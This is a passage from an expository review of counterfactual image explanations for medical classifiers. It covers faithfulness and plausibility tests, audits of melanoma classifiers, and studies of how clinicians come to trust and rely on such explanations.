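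In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) value a poor picture that reveals the right feature above a good one that doesn't. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites earlier work with the same priority.

Restricting the search to realistic images doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. A classifier's score can jump for no good reason even between two realistic images, and a search for the smallest change is likely to find such a jump. To detect these jumps, Bender and colleagues trained a second classifier, starting from different random weights, to reproduce the first one's outputs. They then counted how many of the altered images also changed the second classifier's label, since a quirk of one set of weights is unlikely to appear in both.

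They tried this on patches of tissue, chosen so that all the malignant ones came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. DiME, a diffusion method, changed the classifier's label on 93% of patches, but only 44.6% of those changes also worked on the copy. That leaves about 41% of all patches with an explanation that survives the test. With the researchers' own method, SCE, every change carried over to the copy, although it changed the label on only 53% of patches. (SCE already searches with the help of a smoothed copy of the classifier, so a test that uses another copy suits it.)

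A change that fails on the copy still shows something true about the original classifier, just as an invisible change to the pixels does. But it is a poor guide to what the score usually depends on, which is what the radiologist wants to know.

### A counterfactual without a generator

Kelly and colleagues use ReX, which needs no generator and did best in Blake and colleagues' comparison of heatmaps. ReX covers parts of an image with a blank value, keeps the combinations of visible parts that preserve the label, and divides those into smaller parts. It repeats this many times from different random divisions, then ranks the pixels by their influence and extracts a small set that is enough to produce the label, called a "sufficient explanation". A "complete explanation" must also change the label when ReX blanks it out of the original image, and it usually contains more pixels.

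For a query image that the classifier labels tumour-free, the method works like this:

1. The software has already run ReX on every training image that the classifier labels as a tumour, and has stored the results.
2. It finds the stored image closest to the query image by L2 distance.
3. It takes the pixel values in that image's explanation, removes duplicates and sorts the rest.
4. It places a small rectangle on the query image, at the position where the stored explanation is centred. A doctor could choose the position instead.
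5. It moves the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest values on the list, and runs the classifier after each step. If the image gets too far from the original before the label changes, the software tries a larger rectangle.
6. Once the label changes, it smooths the hard edges and returns the image. If no rectangle works, it returns nothing.

Every edit can thus be traced to a real image that the classifier labelled as a tumour. However, the list contains brightness values without their arrangement, so the method can make a region as bright as a tumour but can't draw a ragged margin. For a missed brain tumour, brightening the region is close to the right explanation, since it shows how much brighter the region had to be for the classifier to label it a tumour. It wouldn't help a radiologist asking about the margin of a mass.

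The researchers tested the method on two existing classifiers. One labels brain MRI slices from a collection of 110 patients with low-grade gliomas (relatively slow-growing brain tumours), and the other labels photographs of skin lesions. They used all the test images that the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly, because a doctor wouldn't yet know which labels were wrong. That gave them 560 slices and 277 lesions. For comparison, they trained GANterfactual and MoPaDi on the same data with default settings, and also tried pasting the stored explanation into the query image.

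An altered image counted as a success if its label had changed and its distance from the original was below a limit. Complete explanations did best at short distances. On the brain slices, they succeeded for 85% of images with a limit of 0.25 in LPIPS or 0.2 in SSIM distance. On the skin lesions, they reached 67% with limits of 0.48 and 0.21. With larger limits on the skin lesions, GANterfactual, MoPaDi and pasting all had higher success rates than complete explanations.

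GANterfactual changed the label of most brain slices too, but under L1 and L2 none of its images came within even the largest distance limit. That limit was greater than the distance between 99% of all pairs of images in the collection, so the GAN's version of a slice differed more from the original than almost any two slices differ from each other.

They also measured how much the altered images differed from one another. The GAN's outputs were nearly identical, so a doctor would see much the same picture for every patient, which can't explain any single decision. MoPaDi showed a similar tendency on skin, but its images of brain slices differed from one another more than the originals did. Kelly and colleagues think that the GAN learned a simple shortcut, and that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse. If one kind of blob always changes the label, training rewards a generator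 for drawing only that blob.

### What that comparison can't establish

The distance measures favour the winning method. It edits one small patch, so its images must stay close to the originals and the distances between patients will hardly change, whereas GANs and diffusion models redraw the whole picture. Default settings and small collections (1,250 skin images in all) probably also put GANs and diffusion models at a disadvantage, and Kelly and colleagues themselves note that generators need more data. The LPIPS limit of 0.48 is also not very strict. TACE's averages were 0.20 or lower, although figures for different kinds of image are only roughly comparable.

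More importantly, the success rates measure validity and proximity, not faithfulness. Invisible noise would score very well on both measures. The case for the method's faithfulness is that its pixel values come from the classifier's own decisions and that no other network draws anything. That is reasonable, but ReX obtains those values by blanking out parts of images, which Blake and colleagues warned that brain-scan networks may misread.

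The method also depends on its reference set. If no stored tumour resembles the patient's, the list of pixel values may be wrong for the case. The edits do not have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and an audit should expose flaws such as labelling an image "tumour" because of a harmless-looking smudge. They leave the question of whether clinicians can use the images to future work.

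### Spotting the generated retina

Plausibility is easier to test, because experts can look at the pictures. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more careful tests in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful*. They used a diffusion model to add signs of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) to photographs of healthy retinas, or to remove them from photographs of diseased ones. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then saw three images at a time, two real and one generated, for at most 20 seconds, and had to pick out the generated one.

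The ophthalmologists found the generated image in 36.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%). Guessing would give 33.3%. With an older method that uses no diffusion model, they found it 90.4% of the time. The new method did less well on OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. The ophthalmologists beat chance for every diagnosis and recognised two thirds of the scans that the software had altered to look healthy. The generator had filled in the cavities but left the retina too thick.

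In another test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 generated ones as healthy or diseased. They were right about 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. The researchers had chosen only generated images that most participants in the first test had taken for real, which weakens this evidence. The confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.41 to 1.65) is also wide, and is compatible with accuracy on generated images as low as 64%.

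Neither test shows that the classifier uses the lesions in the pictures. When the ordinary classifier alone steered the diffusion model, the lesions it added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. To get visible ones, Ilanchezian and colleagues added a second classifier, trained to resist invisible changes, and kept its steering close to the direction the ordinary classifier indicated. The second classifier was less accurate than the ordinary one (74% against 81%, averaged over the classes). The convincing lesions therefore come from two classifiers and a generator, and a doctor would be wrong to attribute them solely to the classifier whose score she is trying to understand.

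### Hearts that cannot exist

A counterfactual made only from parts of real images can still be implausible. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that explains a classifier of heart MRI scans by swapping parts of the heart between patients. The user picks the left chamber, the muscle around it, the right chamber or any combination, and the software replaces it with the same part from another patient. If the label changes from "hypertension" to "no hypertension", the swapped part must be responsible, because everything else stayed the same.

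The researchers made 23,226 such hearts. Swapping the muscle alone never changed the label, although a thickened muscle is one of the first things doctors look for in severe hypertension. A data scientist and a paediatric cardiologist both found the tool useful, but the cardiologist objected that some of the hearts were impossible. The muscle encloses the chamber, so changing the shape of one must change the other. An automatic check missed this problem, because software that outlines the parts of the heart had processed the same kind of images without trouble.

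Guo and colleagues think the impossible anatomy probably explains why the muscle seemed not to matter. But the classifier was mediocre, with an area under the curve of 0.65, and may simply ignore the muscle. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Reshaping the chamber to fit the new muscle would make the heart plausible, but any effect could then come from either change.

Tumours pose the same problem because a growing mass pushes the surrounding tissue aside. The data scientist also doubted that swapping would work in the brain, where the folds have no simple outline to cut along.

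### Several explanations for one image

A faithful and plausible counterfactual image can still mislead if it is the only one shown. In 2025, Bender and colleagues measured how much counterfactuals for the same image differ by generating two per image and comparing which features each had changed. Their diversity score is 0 if both edits change the same features in the same way, and 100 if the edits are unrelated.

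The clearest result comes from artificial pictures of a grey square on a grey background, where changing either the square or the background can reverse the decision. SCE, which blocks its second search from repeating the first edit, scored 95.5. Without the block, it scored 7.4, though it still changed the label on 98% of images. A user of the unblocked version would see nearly the same explanation twice and might well conclude that there was no other.

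The evidence on tumours is less settled. SCE scored 33.6 on the tissue patches in 2025. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) reran it on tumour patches with a planted hospital difference, where it scored 0.0. Their new method, DiDAE, scored 7.9, although it was built to produce varied edits. Either most patches have one dominant explanation, or the methods are bad at finding the others.

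### A slightly different picture or classifier

The explanation can also change after a very small change in the image. Once the stored explanations exist, the causal method always gives the same result for the same slice. But if two stored tumours lie at distances of 12.1 and 12.2 from the query slice, a slightly brighter repeat scan could reverse their order, and the software would then edit a different part of the brain.

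The figures for tumour images come from a related experiment, which uses the same image but replaces the classifier with a retrained copy. The table gives the share of label changes that also occurred with the copy in the two studies by Bender's group.

| Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 29.2% | 33.6% |
| DiME | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| FastDiME | 60.0% | 38.4% |
| SCE | 100% | 78.9% |
| DAE | not tested | 63.3% |
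| DiDAE | not tested | 61.7% |

Even with the best method in 2026, about a fifth of the explanations no longer held for a classifier that imitates the original. The results differ so much between the two years that a gap of a few percentage points is not a good reason to choose one method over another, and several of the 2026 figures come from a single run.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, note that counterfactuals in general often become invalid after slight changes to a model, which matters whenever a hospital updates its software. *RobustX* (2025) illustrates why with two counterfactuals for the same input, one exactly on the decision boundary and the other well beyond it. A small shift of the boundary can invalidate the first. The second is safer, but it alters the input more than was needed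 to change the decision.

### Missing devices and surplus lesions

Generators also make unintended changes. In the X-rays of Singla and colleagues, nearly half of the pacemakers were no longer detectable after the edit. Newer models still have this problem. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) report in *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* that diffusion edits of chest X-rays often distort regions outside the target, which they call structural drift.

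In the retinal study, a setting controls how strongly the software penalises distance from the original photograph. At 0.7, the strongest of the published settings, the generator added a few small lesions to healthy retinas, and the label changed in all but 4.1% of cases. At 0.3 the label changed every time, and the lesions were more numerous and had sharper outlines. At 0.2 the generator added large bright lesions and altered the blood vessels. For most of these retinas, the extra lesions came from the setting and weren't needed to change the label. A doctor who counted them would overestimate how much disease the classifier requires to change its label.

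The generator never drew some signs of disease, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, which occurs in advanced retinopathy. The training data contained few examples of this bleeding, and Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not have used it either. It's impossible to tell from the images alone whether the classifier ignores this sign or the generator can't draw it.

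An obvious remedy is to lock most of the image. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) lets the diffusion model redraw only the box that somebody has marked around a lesion. This prevents the model from altering the clip elsewhere in the breast, but it also means the method cannot reveal whether the classifier was using a shortcut outside the box.

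### Checks that a careful user can run

The easiest check is to run the original classifier on the finished image, as the doctor will see it. The causal method smooths its edits after it last runs the classifier, and the smoothing could undo the change of label. Other methods predict the change from the image's code, and that prediction may not hold once the code is decoded into a picture. Bender and colleagues give an example from 2026 with a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. For edits to the water jet, 444 images were predicted to change label, but only 109 did when the original classifier scored the decoded pictures. In 92 of those 109, the intended feature had also moved in the intended direction. For another feature, 309 predicted changes fell to four.

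Comparing two generators takes more work. If a GAN and a diffusion model both make the margin of the mass more ragged, the change is less likely to be specific to one generator. But two generators trained on the same mammograms may have learned the same associations, so a method without a generator is a better check. If the two generators produce different changes, the result is harder to interpret, because both images may correctly explain the same decision.

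Testing the generator on cases where the correct output is known also helps. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) uses scans with artificial disease, for which the true healthy image exists. It compares the generator's "healthy" version with that image, so any difference in the anatomy comes from the generator.

The most demanding check is to plant a shortcut. A developer could put a small white square in the corner of every cancer mammogram in a training set, train a classifier on that set, and confirm that removing the square lowers its scores. A faithful counterfactual method should then add or remove the square. If it draws ragged masses and leaves the square unchanged, its images explain the data rather than this classifier. A hospital can't retrain a commercial product, so it would have to run the test on a stand-in classifier.

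Bender and colleagues similarly filtered the training pictures of the fireboats so that a water jet went with one of the two labels. DiDAE ranked the jet first among the features that changed the classifier's decision. On the tumour patches, where the hospital was the planted shortcut, they retrained the classifier on each method's counterfactuals and measured the gain as the share of its errors that disappeared, so a fall in the error rate from 40% to 26% would be a gain of 35%. DiDAE's gain averaged 35%, give or take 10 points between runs, and SCE's was 22.2%. DiME's counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse (−3.9%). The researchers used a classifier trained without the shortcut, rather than a pathologist, to identify the spurious edits, so the gains don't show that a person could have spotted the problem in the pictures.

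The researchers trust this measure more than their scores for individual images, which can't distinguish a meaningful edit from an invisible pattern that fools several classifiers at once. But planted shortcuts are usually easy ones. In the tumour patches, the hospital predicted the label every time, whereas a real shortcut might be a faint difference in staining that holds for only six patients in ten.

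## Using many counterfactuals to audit melanoma classifiers

A single counterfactual image can't show what a melanoma classifier generally relies on. If the "malignant" version of a mole is darker, has more colours and sits on pinker skin, any of these changes may have raised the score, and the next mole may change in different ways. But if the malignant version is darker in most of a hundred pairs, each of a different mole, the classifier probably relies partly on darkness. Together, these local explanations form a global one, which developers, hospitals and regulators need more than they need an account of any single decision.

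Using more counterfactuals doesn't correct a generator's systematic biases, however. If a generator darkens the surrounding skin whenever it darkens the mole, a thousand image pairs will all contain both changes, and auditors can't tell from them which change the classifier responds to.

### Five classifiers and ten generators

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers on the task of telling melanomas from harmless lookalikes. The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The classifiers were:

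- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a famous academic classifier, trained on the original data.
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier. A later version has approval for use in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps for the general public. The researchers extracted the networks from the apps' Android files.
- SIIM-ISIC, a slimmed-down copy of the winner of a 2020 competition, with three networks instead of 90.

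The developers of some other well-known classifiers declined to share their weights.

For the audit, the researchers used 20,260 images from the ISIC 2019 collection and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online skin atlases. The ISIC images are dermoscopic, meaning that doctors took them through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. They used a third set, DDI, only to measure the classifiers' accuracy, which was unsatisfactory for all of them. DDI has 282 photographs with biopsy-proven diagnoses and a wide range of skin tones, and none of the classifiers could have been trained on it.

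DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate generator for each classifier and each of the two larger collections, using a modified version of the GAN method of Singla and colleagues. From each real lesion, a generator produced one version with a target score of 0.05 and another with a target of 0.95. The dermatologists compared these two versions. If a generator blurs everything it produces, both versions are blurred, so the dermatologists won't mistake the blur for something the classifier uses.

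These edits are not minimal, because the researchers reduced the weight on preserving the original image from 100 to 3 to produce changes that people could see.

They also changed the GAN's discriminator so that it checks only whether images look real, and no longer whether they match the target score. Checking the match can lead the generator to add features that merely accompany a high score. To test this, the researchers put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image in a generator's training data. The classifier had trained on images without the dot, so it could not have learned to use it. The original method still altered the dot, while the modified one did not. A red dot is easy to separate from a mole, though, so the test provides little evidence about features that blend into the lesion.

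### What the dermatologists recorded

The audit included a pair only if the classifier gave its two images different labels and neither of two dermatologists saw obvious artefacts. A lesion also had to meet these criteria for all five classifiers, so that the classifiers could be compared on the same cases. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

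The same two dermatologists then examined each pair independently, without knowing which version was which or which classifier the pair came from. They chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then named every feature that differed and recorded which image had more of it. For the first 100 pairs, they typed their answers freely. The researchers grouped these answers into a list, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

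The researchers scored each feature by the share of all readings that recorded it in the malignant version and the share that recorded it in the benign version. Suppose two dermatologists each read 100 pairs, giving 200 readings. If 90 readings record a darker lesion in the malignant version, 20 record one in the benign version, and the rest record no difference, the shares are 45% and 10%. Because the first share is more than twice the second, "darker lesion" counts as a malignant feature for this classifier. With shares of 25% and 15%, it would count as neither malignant nor benign.

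The share depends partly on how many lesions could show the feature, how readily the generator draws it and how easily a dermatologist notices it, so it doesn't measure how strongly the feature affects the score. Small gaps between classifiers also mean little, since with 100 lesions chance alone can move a share of 42% by about ten points in either direction. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports that the two readers usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared.

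### Pigment, and the skin around it

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers and on both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The table lists the main findings.

| Feature | Classifiers | Version with more of it | Do dermatologists use it for melanoma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | All five | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
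| More colours in the lesion | All five | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network (dermoscopic images) | DeepDerm, Scanoma, SSCD | Malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Mainly SIIM-ISIC | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Pinker surroundings | Most | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | No |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Several | Depends on the classifier | Not in the guidelines |
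| Hair | Several | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on photographs | No |
| Net-like texture of nearby skin | Scanoma, ModelDerm | Benign | No |
| Darker surrounding skin (photographs) | All, most strongly SIIM-ISIC | Malignant | No |

The classifiers agreed much more about the lesion than about its surroundings. The clearest disagreement was over pinkness, which lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's. Pinkness appeared most often for SIIM-ISIC, differing in one direction in 42% of dermoscopic pairs. The pink tint often covered the whole image evenly, which suggests that it came from lighting or a camera setting rather than the patient's skin.

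Unlike the other classifiers, ModelDerm agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance would predict about which version of a dermoscopic image looked more malignant. It had not been trained on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often on both kinds of image, but other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier can agree more with dermatologists and still be worse at detecting melanoma.

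### Changing the colour and nothing else

The generated pairs change several features at once, so DeGrave and colleagues also tested one feature by itself. They chose colour balance, which can be changed with a formula, whereas no existing tool could add an irregular pigment network without altering anything else. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 ISIC images by a fixed amount in various directions and compared the classifiers' scores before and after. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's, as in the counterfactual pairs. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm, which would take a mole's score from 0.60 to 0.43 and switch its label at a threshold of 0.5.

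The test is good evidence about colour because it uses real images and no generator. It does not validate the other features, although the researchers say it does. A generator might handle a tint correctly and still confuse hair with skin texture.

The team's findings on brightness were less conclusive. The darker surrounding skin in the malignant photographs could mean that the classifiers give higher scores to people with dark skin, or to anyone whose picture is badly lit. According to DeGrave's thesis, the team brightened and darkened photographs in three ways, and the conclusions varied considerably with the method. Either explanation would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since many cameras are designed to get the exposure and colour of light skin right.

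A hospital can act on the finding about colour by standardising its lighting and camera settings, without waiting for a better classifier. DeGrave and colleagues advise regulators to check that a classifier's test data include the lighting, cameras and skin tones found where it will be used.

### The generator shows the change, and the doctor names it

In this kind of audit, the software produces a difference that changes the classifier's score, and dermatologists have to name the difference and judge whether it matters. *Explaining counterfactual images* (Traynis, 2023), a short piece in the same journal, describes the method this way, with physicians identifying the medically meaningful features in the generated images.

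A heatmap would have given the dermatologists much less information. DeGrave and colleagues tried three heatmap methods on the same kind of image and learned little except that the classifier may have relied on the lesion.

A doctor's judgement of a feature can change. The 2023 preprint lists brown spots on nearby skin among the features of debatable relevance, noting that they can be a sign of age or sun exposure. DeGrave's thesis cites a later study that found sun-damaged skin more often around melanomas than around benign moles. If that finding is confirmed, the classifiers were using a real clue that isn't in the guidelines yet. It may still be a poor clue for a young patient with no sun damage, and a classifier may give even a medically sound feature the wrong weight.

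Both readers also co-authored the study. The blinding kept them from favouring a particular classifier, but they knew the audit's purpose and may share habits of description. Other dermatologists could repeat the reading, because the team has published the generators' weights as *Dermatology AI audit* (2023).

### Measuring the pairs instead

Another way to combine many pairs is to choose a quantity that doctors already measure and compute it before and after the edit. Singla and colleagues did this with the heart-to-chest ratio in their X-rays. For fluid around the lungs, they scored how healthy the lower outer corner of the lung looked, since fluid collects there and blunts its normally sharp angle.

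Comparing each image with its own edited version makes small effects visible. Suppose the heart ratio runs from 0.40 to 0.60 among patients, and the edits raise it by 0.03. Natural variation could easily hide that difference between two groups of different patients, but the same increase recurs when each image is compared with its edited version. Measurement also gives the size of a change, whereas the dermatologists' counts give only its frequency. But somebody has to choose what to measure in advance, and nobody would have thought to measure the texture of the skin beside a mole.

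For a melanoma, the obvious quantities are the diameter and the irregularity of the border. Software could outline the lesion in both versions, find the widest distance across it, and compute

border irregularity = perimeter² / (4π × area),

which is 1 for a perfect circle, about 1.27 for a square and higher for a ragged outline. A photograph often has no scale, but that hardly matters here, because both versions of the lesion come from the same picture.

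DeGrave and colleagues had dermatologists judge changes in lesion size and uneven borders by eye, rather than measuring them. Uneven borders were among the more frequent differences for ModelDerm on photographs. The dermatologists sometimes saw the skin darken just around the lesion, which outlining software could mistake for a wider mole. Finding no change in diameter would also be ambiguous, since DeGrave and colleagues warn that generators of this type struggle with large changes of shape and may rarely alter a lesion's size.

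### An audit of classifiers with known targets

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined whether such an audit finds what a classifier really uses, a question that DeGrave and colleagues had left mostly open. They trained a diffusion model with seven adjustable inputs, one for each feature on a standard checklist for melanoma. To test a feature, they raised its input from 0 to 1, kept the other inputs and the starting noise fixed, and recorded the change in the classifier's logit, the quantity z that it converts into a score between 0 and 1. They directly measured only one property of the lesion, its darkness inside an automatic outline, so diameter and border remain unmeasured here as well.

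The inputs were far from independent. A separate network rated the features, and only four of the seven inputs raised the rating of their own feature more than any other input did. These were the inputs for the pigment network, blood vessels, patches of pigmentation and regression (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred). Even the pigmentation input raised the rating for blue-white veil more than its own, by 7.2 standard deviations compared with 3.2.

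To check the audit, the researchers trained control classifiers to detect one feature each and tested whether the audit would identify that feature. The first attempt failed the test under a rule they had set in advance. According to the audit, a control meant to detect the blue-white veil responded far more to blood vessels and pigmentation. The audit may well have described this control correctly, because the veil is so rare that the control's "high" and "low" training images differed less in veil than in blood vessels.

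They then built better controls by pairing images that differed in one feature and matched closely on the other six. The audit found the right feature in all 16 of these controls. It also found the right feature in all 12 controls that used labels from a different network, though these covered only three features because there were too few matching pairs for regression. They set the rules for the new controls after the first failure but before the new controls had produced any results.

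The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which no longer had any real relationship to the images. Of these, 11 still responded more to pigmentation than to any of the other three features. This weakens one of the main results of the 2023 audit, because pigmentation may rank first partly because darkening a lesion is a large, obvious change, and image classifiers may react to any such change. However, the classifiers trained on unshuffled labels had an average response to pigmentation about four times that of the shuffled ones, relative to the normal spread of each classifier's outputs.

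Pigmentation raised the output of all 15 classifiers trained on the ISIC 2020 collection by an average of 3.12, enough to take a score of 0.10 to about 0.72. It also raised the output of all six classifiers trained on another collection, HAM10000. The researchers estimated that overall colour contributed about as much to the effect as the pigmentation itself, although most of the variation remained unexplained. Varying only the target colour of an image also changed the outputs, which fits the earlier finding about pinkness.

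The study is a preprint, its images are only 128 by 128 pixels, and no dermatologist looked at them. The researchers trained all of the classifiers themselves, so the results are not direct evidence about any product on sale. Still, shuffled-label classifiers are easy to add to any audit, and without them it is hard to know how large a response must be to be meaningful.

### Features that an audit can miss

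An audit finds a feature only if the generator can change it and a person can name the change. DeGrave's thesis lists dozens of features that differed in at least one dermoscopic pair. Rulers and surgical ink are not among them, unless "prominence of artifacts" covers them. Yet Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which ink marks on the skin reduced the specificity of a certified melanoma classifier from 84.1% to 45.8%. The five audited classifiers may not use ink. Alternatively, ink may be too rare in the images for a generator to learn to add or remove it, or the screening may have removed the lesions where it appeared. A feature's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that a classifier doesn't use it.

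Some features may have no name. Classifiers can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find hard, and researchers have only partly explained how. If a melanoma classifier used a pattern like that, a dermatologist might look at the change in a counterfactual image and not record it.

The findings from auditing one version of a classifier also may not hold for the next. When Rahman and colleagues retrained the same network designs from different random starting points, the response to pigmentation kept its direction every time, but its size varied. In three of the 15 classifiers, it was no longer the largest of the four main effects. Changing the training data made more difference. Regression raised the output of the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers by 2.17 on average, but it raised the output of the six HAM10000 classifiers by only 0.53, and the effect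 was clearly above zero in just one of the HAM10000 classifiers.

DeGrave and colleagues audited a different version of ModelDerm from the one approved in Europe, because the developers wouldn't release the newer weights. Even with those weights, each update would need a new generator, which took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card, and dermatologists would have to examine the new counterfactuals. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that the method could readily be applied to radiology and pathology. The effort would be easier to justify there for a classifier that many hospitals use than for one whose developer replaces it every few months.

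## What readers learn from counterfactuals, and whether they trust the right decisions

An audit can show a developer or a hospital what a classifier tends to rely on, but the radiologist with the disputed mammogram has only one altered image and a few minutes. That image might make her feel that she understands the classifier, help her predict what it will do with other mammograms, or help her notice that it is wrong about this one. Any of these effects can occur without the others. Her patient benefits mainly if she notices an error, but most studies have measured the feeling of understanding, probably because that requires only a questionnaire.

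### More trust is not better reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Cases where the radiologist and the classifier agree from the start provide little evidence of it, so this example uses 100 hypothetical mammograms on which they disagree. The classifier is right on 60 of them and the radiologist on 40. Without an explanation, she accepts the classifier's answer half the time, regardless of who is right. She therefore accepts 30 of the classifier's 60 correct answers, keeps 20 of her own 40, and gets 50 right.

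Suppose an explanation makes the classifier more convincing, and she now defers to it 70% of the time. She accepts 42 of its correct answers and keeps 12 of her own, so she gets 54 right. Her accuracy has risen, and she would probably say she trusts the classifier more. But she is no better at telling its good decisions from its bad ones. She gained only because the classifier was right more often than she was. If it had been right about only 40 of the 100, the same explanation would have lowered her correct answers from 50 to 46.

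An explanation that improved a reader's reliance would make her defer to the classifier more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Following a wrong prediction is called over-reliance, and ignoring a right one is called under-reliance. A study can detect an improvement only if it includes enough wrong predictions and reports the results for them separately.

### Feeling that one understands

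Singla and colleagues showed their counterfactual X-rays to 12 radiology residents, doctors who had finished medical school and spent at least a year in specialist training. The study used six X-rays, of which the classifier scored two high for an enlarged heart, two low and two in between. For each X-ray, a resident made a diagnosis, saw the classifier's decision, and then rated the statement "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment" from 1 to 5 under four conditions.

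| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 3.14 |
| Heatmap | 3.31 |
| CycleGAN images | 3.24 |
| Counterfactual video | 3.72 |

The counterfactual video did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.018), and no other difference was significant. The abstract correctly reports that counterfactuals were the only method to improve understanding significantly over no explanation, but this doesn't mean they did better than heatmaps, and on these figures they may not have. The p-values are also rough, because the analysis treats the 72 ratings for each condition as if they came from 72 people.

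When residents saw no explanation, they still claimed some understanding of the classifier in 23 responses, either because its decision was correct or because they assumed that it measured the heart as a doctor would. So people can feel that they understand a classifier without being shown how it decides. Residents complained that the heatmaps covered part of the heart and left out its border, which a doctor needs to judge the heart's width. In 33 responses, residents said that the counterfactual video had improved their understanding.

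In 17 responses, however, they noticed changes in the counterfactual video unrelated to heart size, such as in density or brightness. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use these as shortcuts, though the generator could equally have introduced them.

The paper is inconsistent about which explanation the residents found most helpful. According to the text, they chose the counterfactual in 57% of responses. The results table gives averages of 0.24 for the counterfactual, 0.18 for the heatmap, 0.16 for the CycleGAN and 0.05 for no explanation. If these are shares of responses, they should add up to about 1, but they add up to 0.63. Replacing 0.24 with 0.57 would bring the total to 0.96 and fit the reported test statistic much better, so the table is probably wrong. However, the standard deviation printed beside 0.24 is correct for that value, so it isn't a simple misprint.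 Both versions put the counterfactual first, but it's hard to say more than that.

Before seeing any explanation, the residents said whether they agreed with the classifier, so the study can't show whether a counterfactual would have changed their minds, let alone for the better.

Clinicians don't always rate counterfactuals highest. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a preprint by Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), compared three kinds of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. The software predicted which hospital patients would deteriorate within 24 hours, using tables of measurements such as heart rate, so the study involved neither images nor tumours. The clinicians saw attributions (a number for how much each measurement contributed to the score), counterfactuals and short rules. On a scale from −2 to +2, they agreed most strongly that attributions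 had increased their trust in the predictions (0.54, against 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules). Attributions also did best for understanding the model.

Two features of the design favoured attributions. The researchers added to the attribution chart any measurement that appeared in the other two explanations, so the chart contained more information. They also measured influence by asking clinicians to rank the five most important measurements, and an attribution chart more or less provides that ranking. Still, the result fits the Dutch interviews, in which clinicians liked a chart they could take in at a glance. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several kinds of explanation together. Because all five patient cases were invented and meant to be high-risk, the study provides no evidence on whether clinicians would catch errors.

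Clinicians' opinions of an explanation may also be a poor guide to how they use it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which 19 intensive-care physicians made prescription decisions in a simulated ward while a device tracked their gaze. They paid more attention to unsafe AI recommendations than to safe ones, but they didn't look at the explanations any more closely when the advice was unsafe, which is when an explanation ought to be most useful. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were also didn't correlate with how long they had looked at them.

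Few studies have measured how AI explanations of any kind affect clinicians' trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) and found ten that had done so with practising clinicians. Five reported more trust, three found no significant effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

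### Predicting what the classifier will say

Asking people to predict the classifier's decisions is a stricter test than a questionnaire. They should do fairly well if they know what it uses, but not if they only feel well informed.

Mertes and colleagues used laypeople and a classifier that looks for pneumonia in X-rays to compare their GANterfactual images with two kinds of heatmap, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards through the network and assigns each unit a share of the score. The team reports that counterfactuals led to significantly better mental models, meaning people's ideas of how the classifier works, and to more satisfaction and trust. They chose laypeople because a person who can't read an X-ray depends entirely on the explanation. Pneumonia also suits counterfactuals because it shows up as a cloudy texture, which a heatmap's coloured patches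 can't show.

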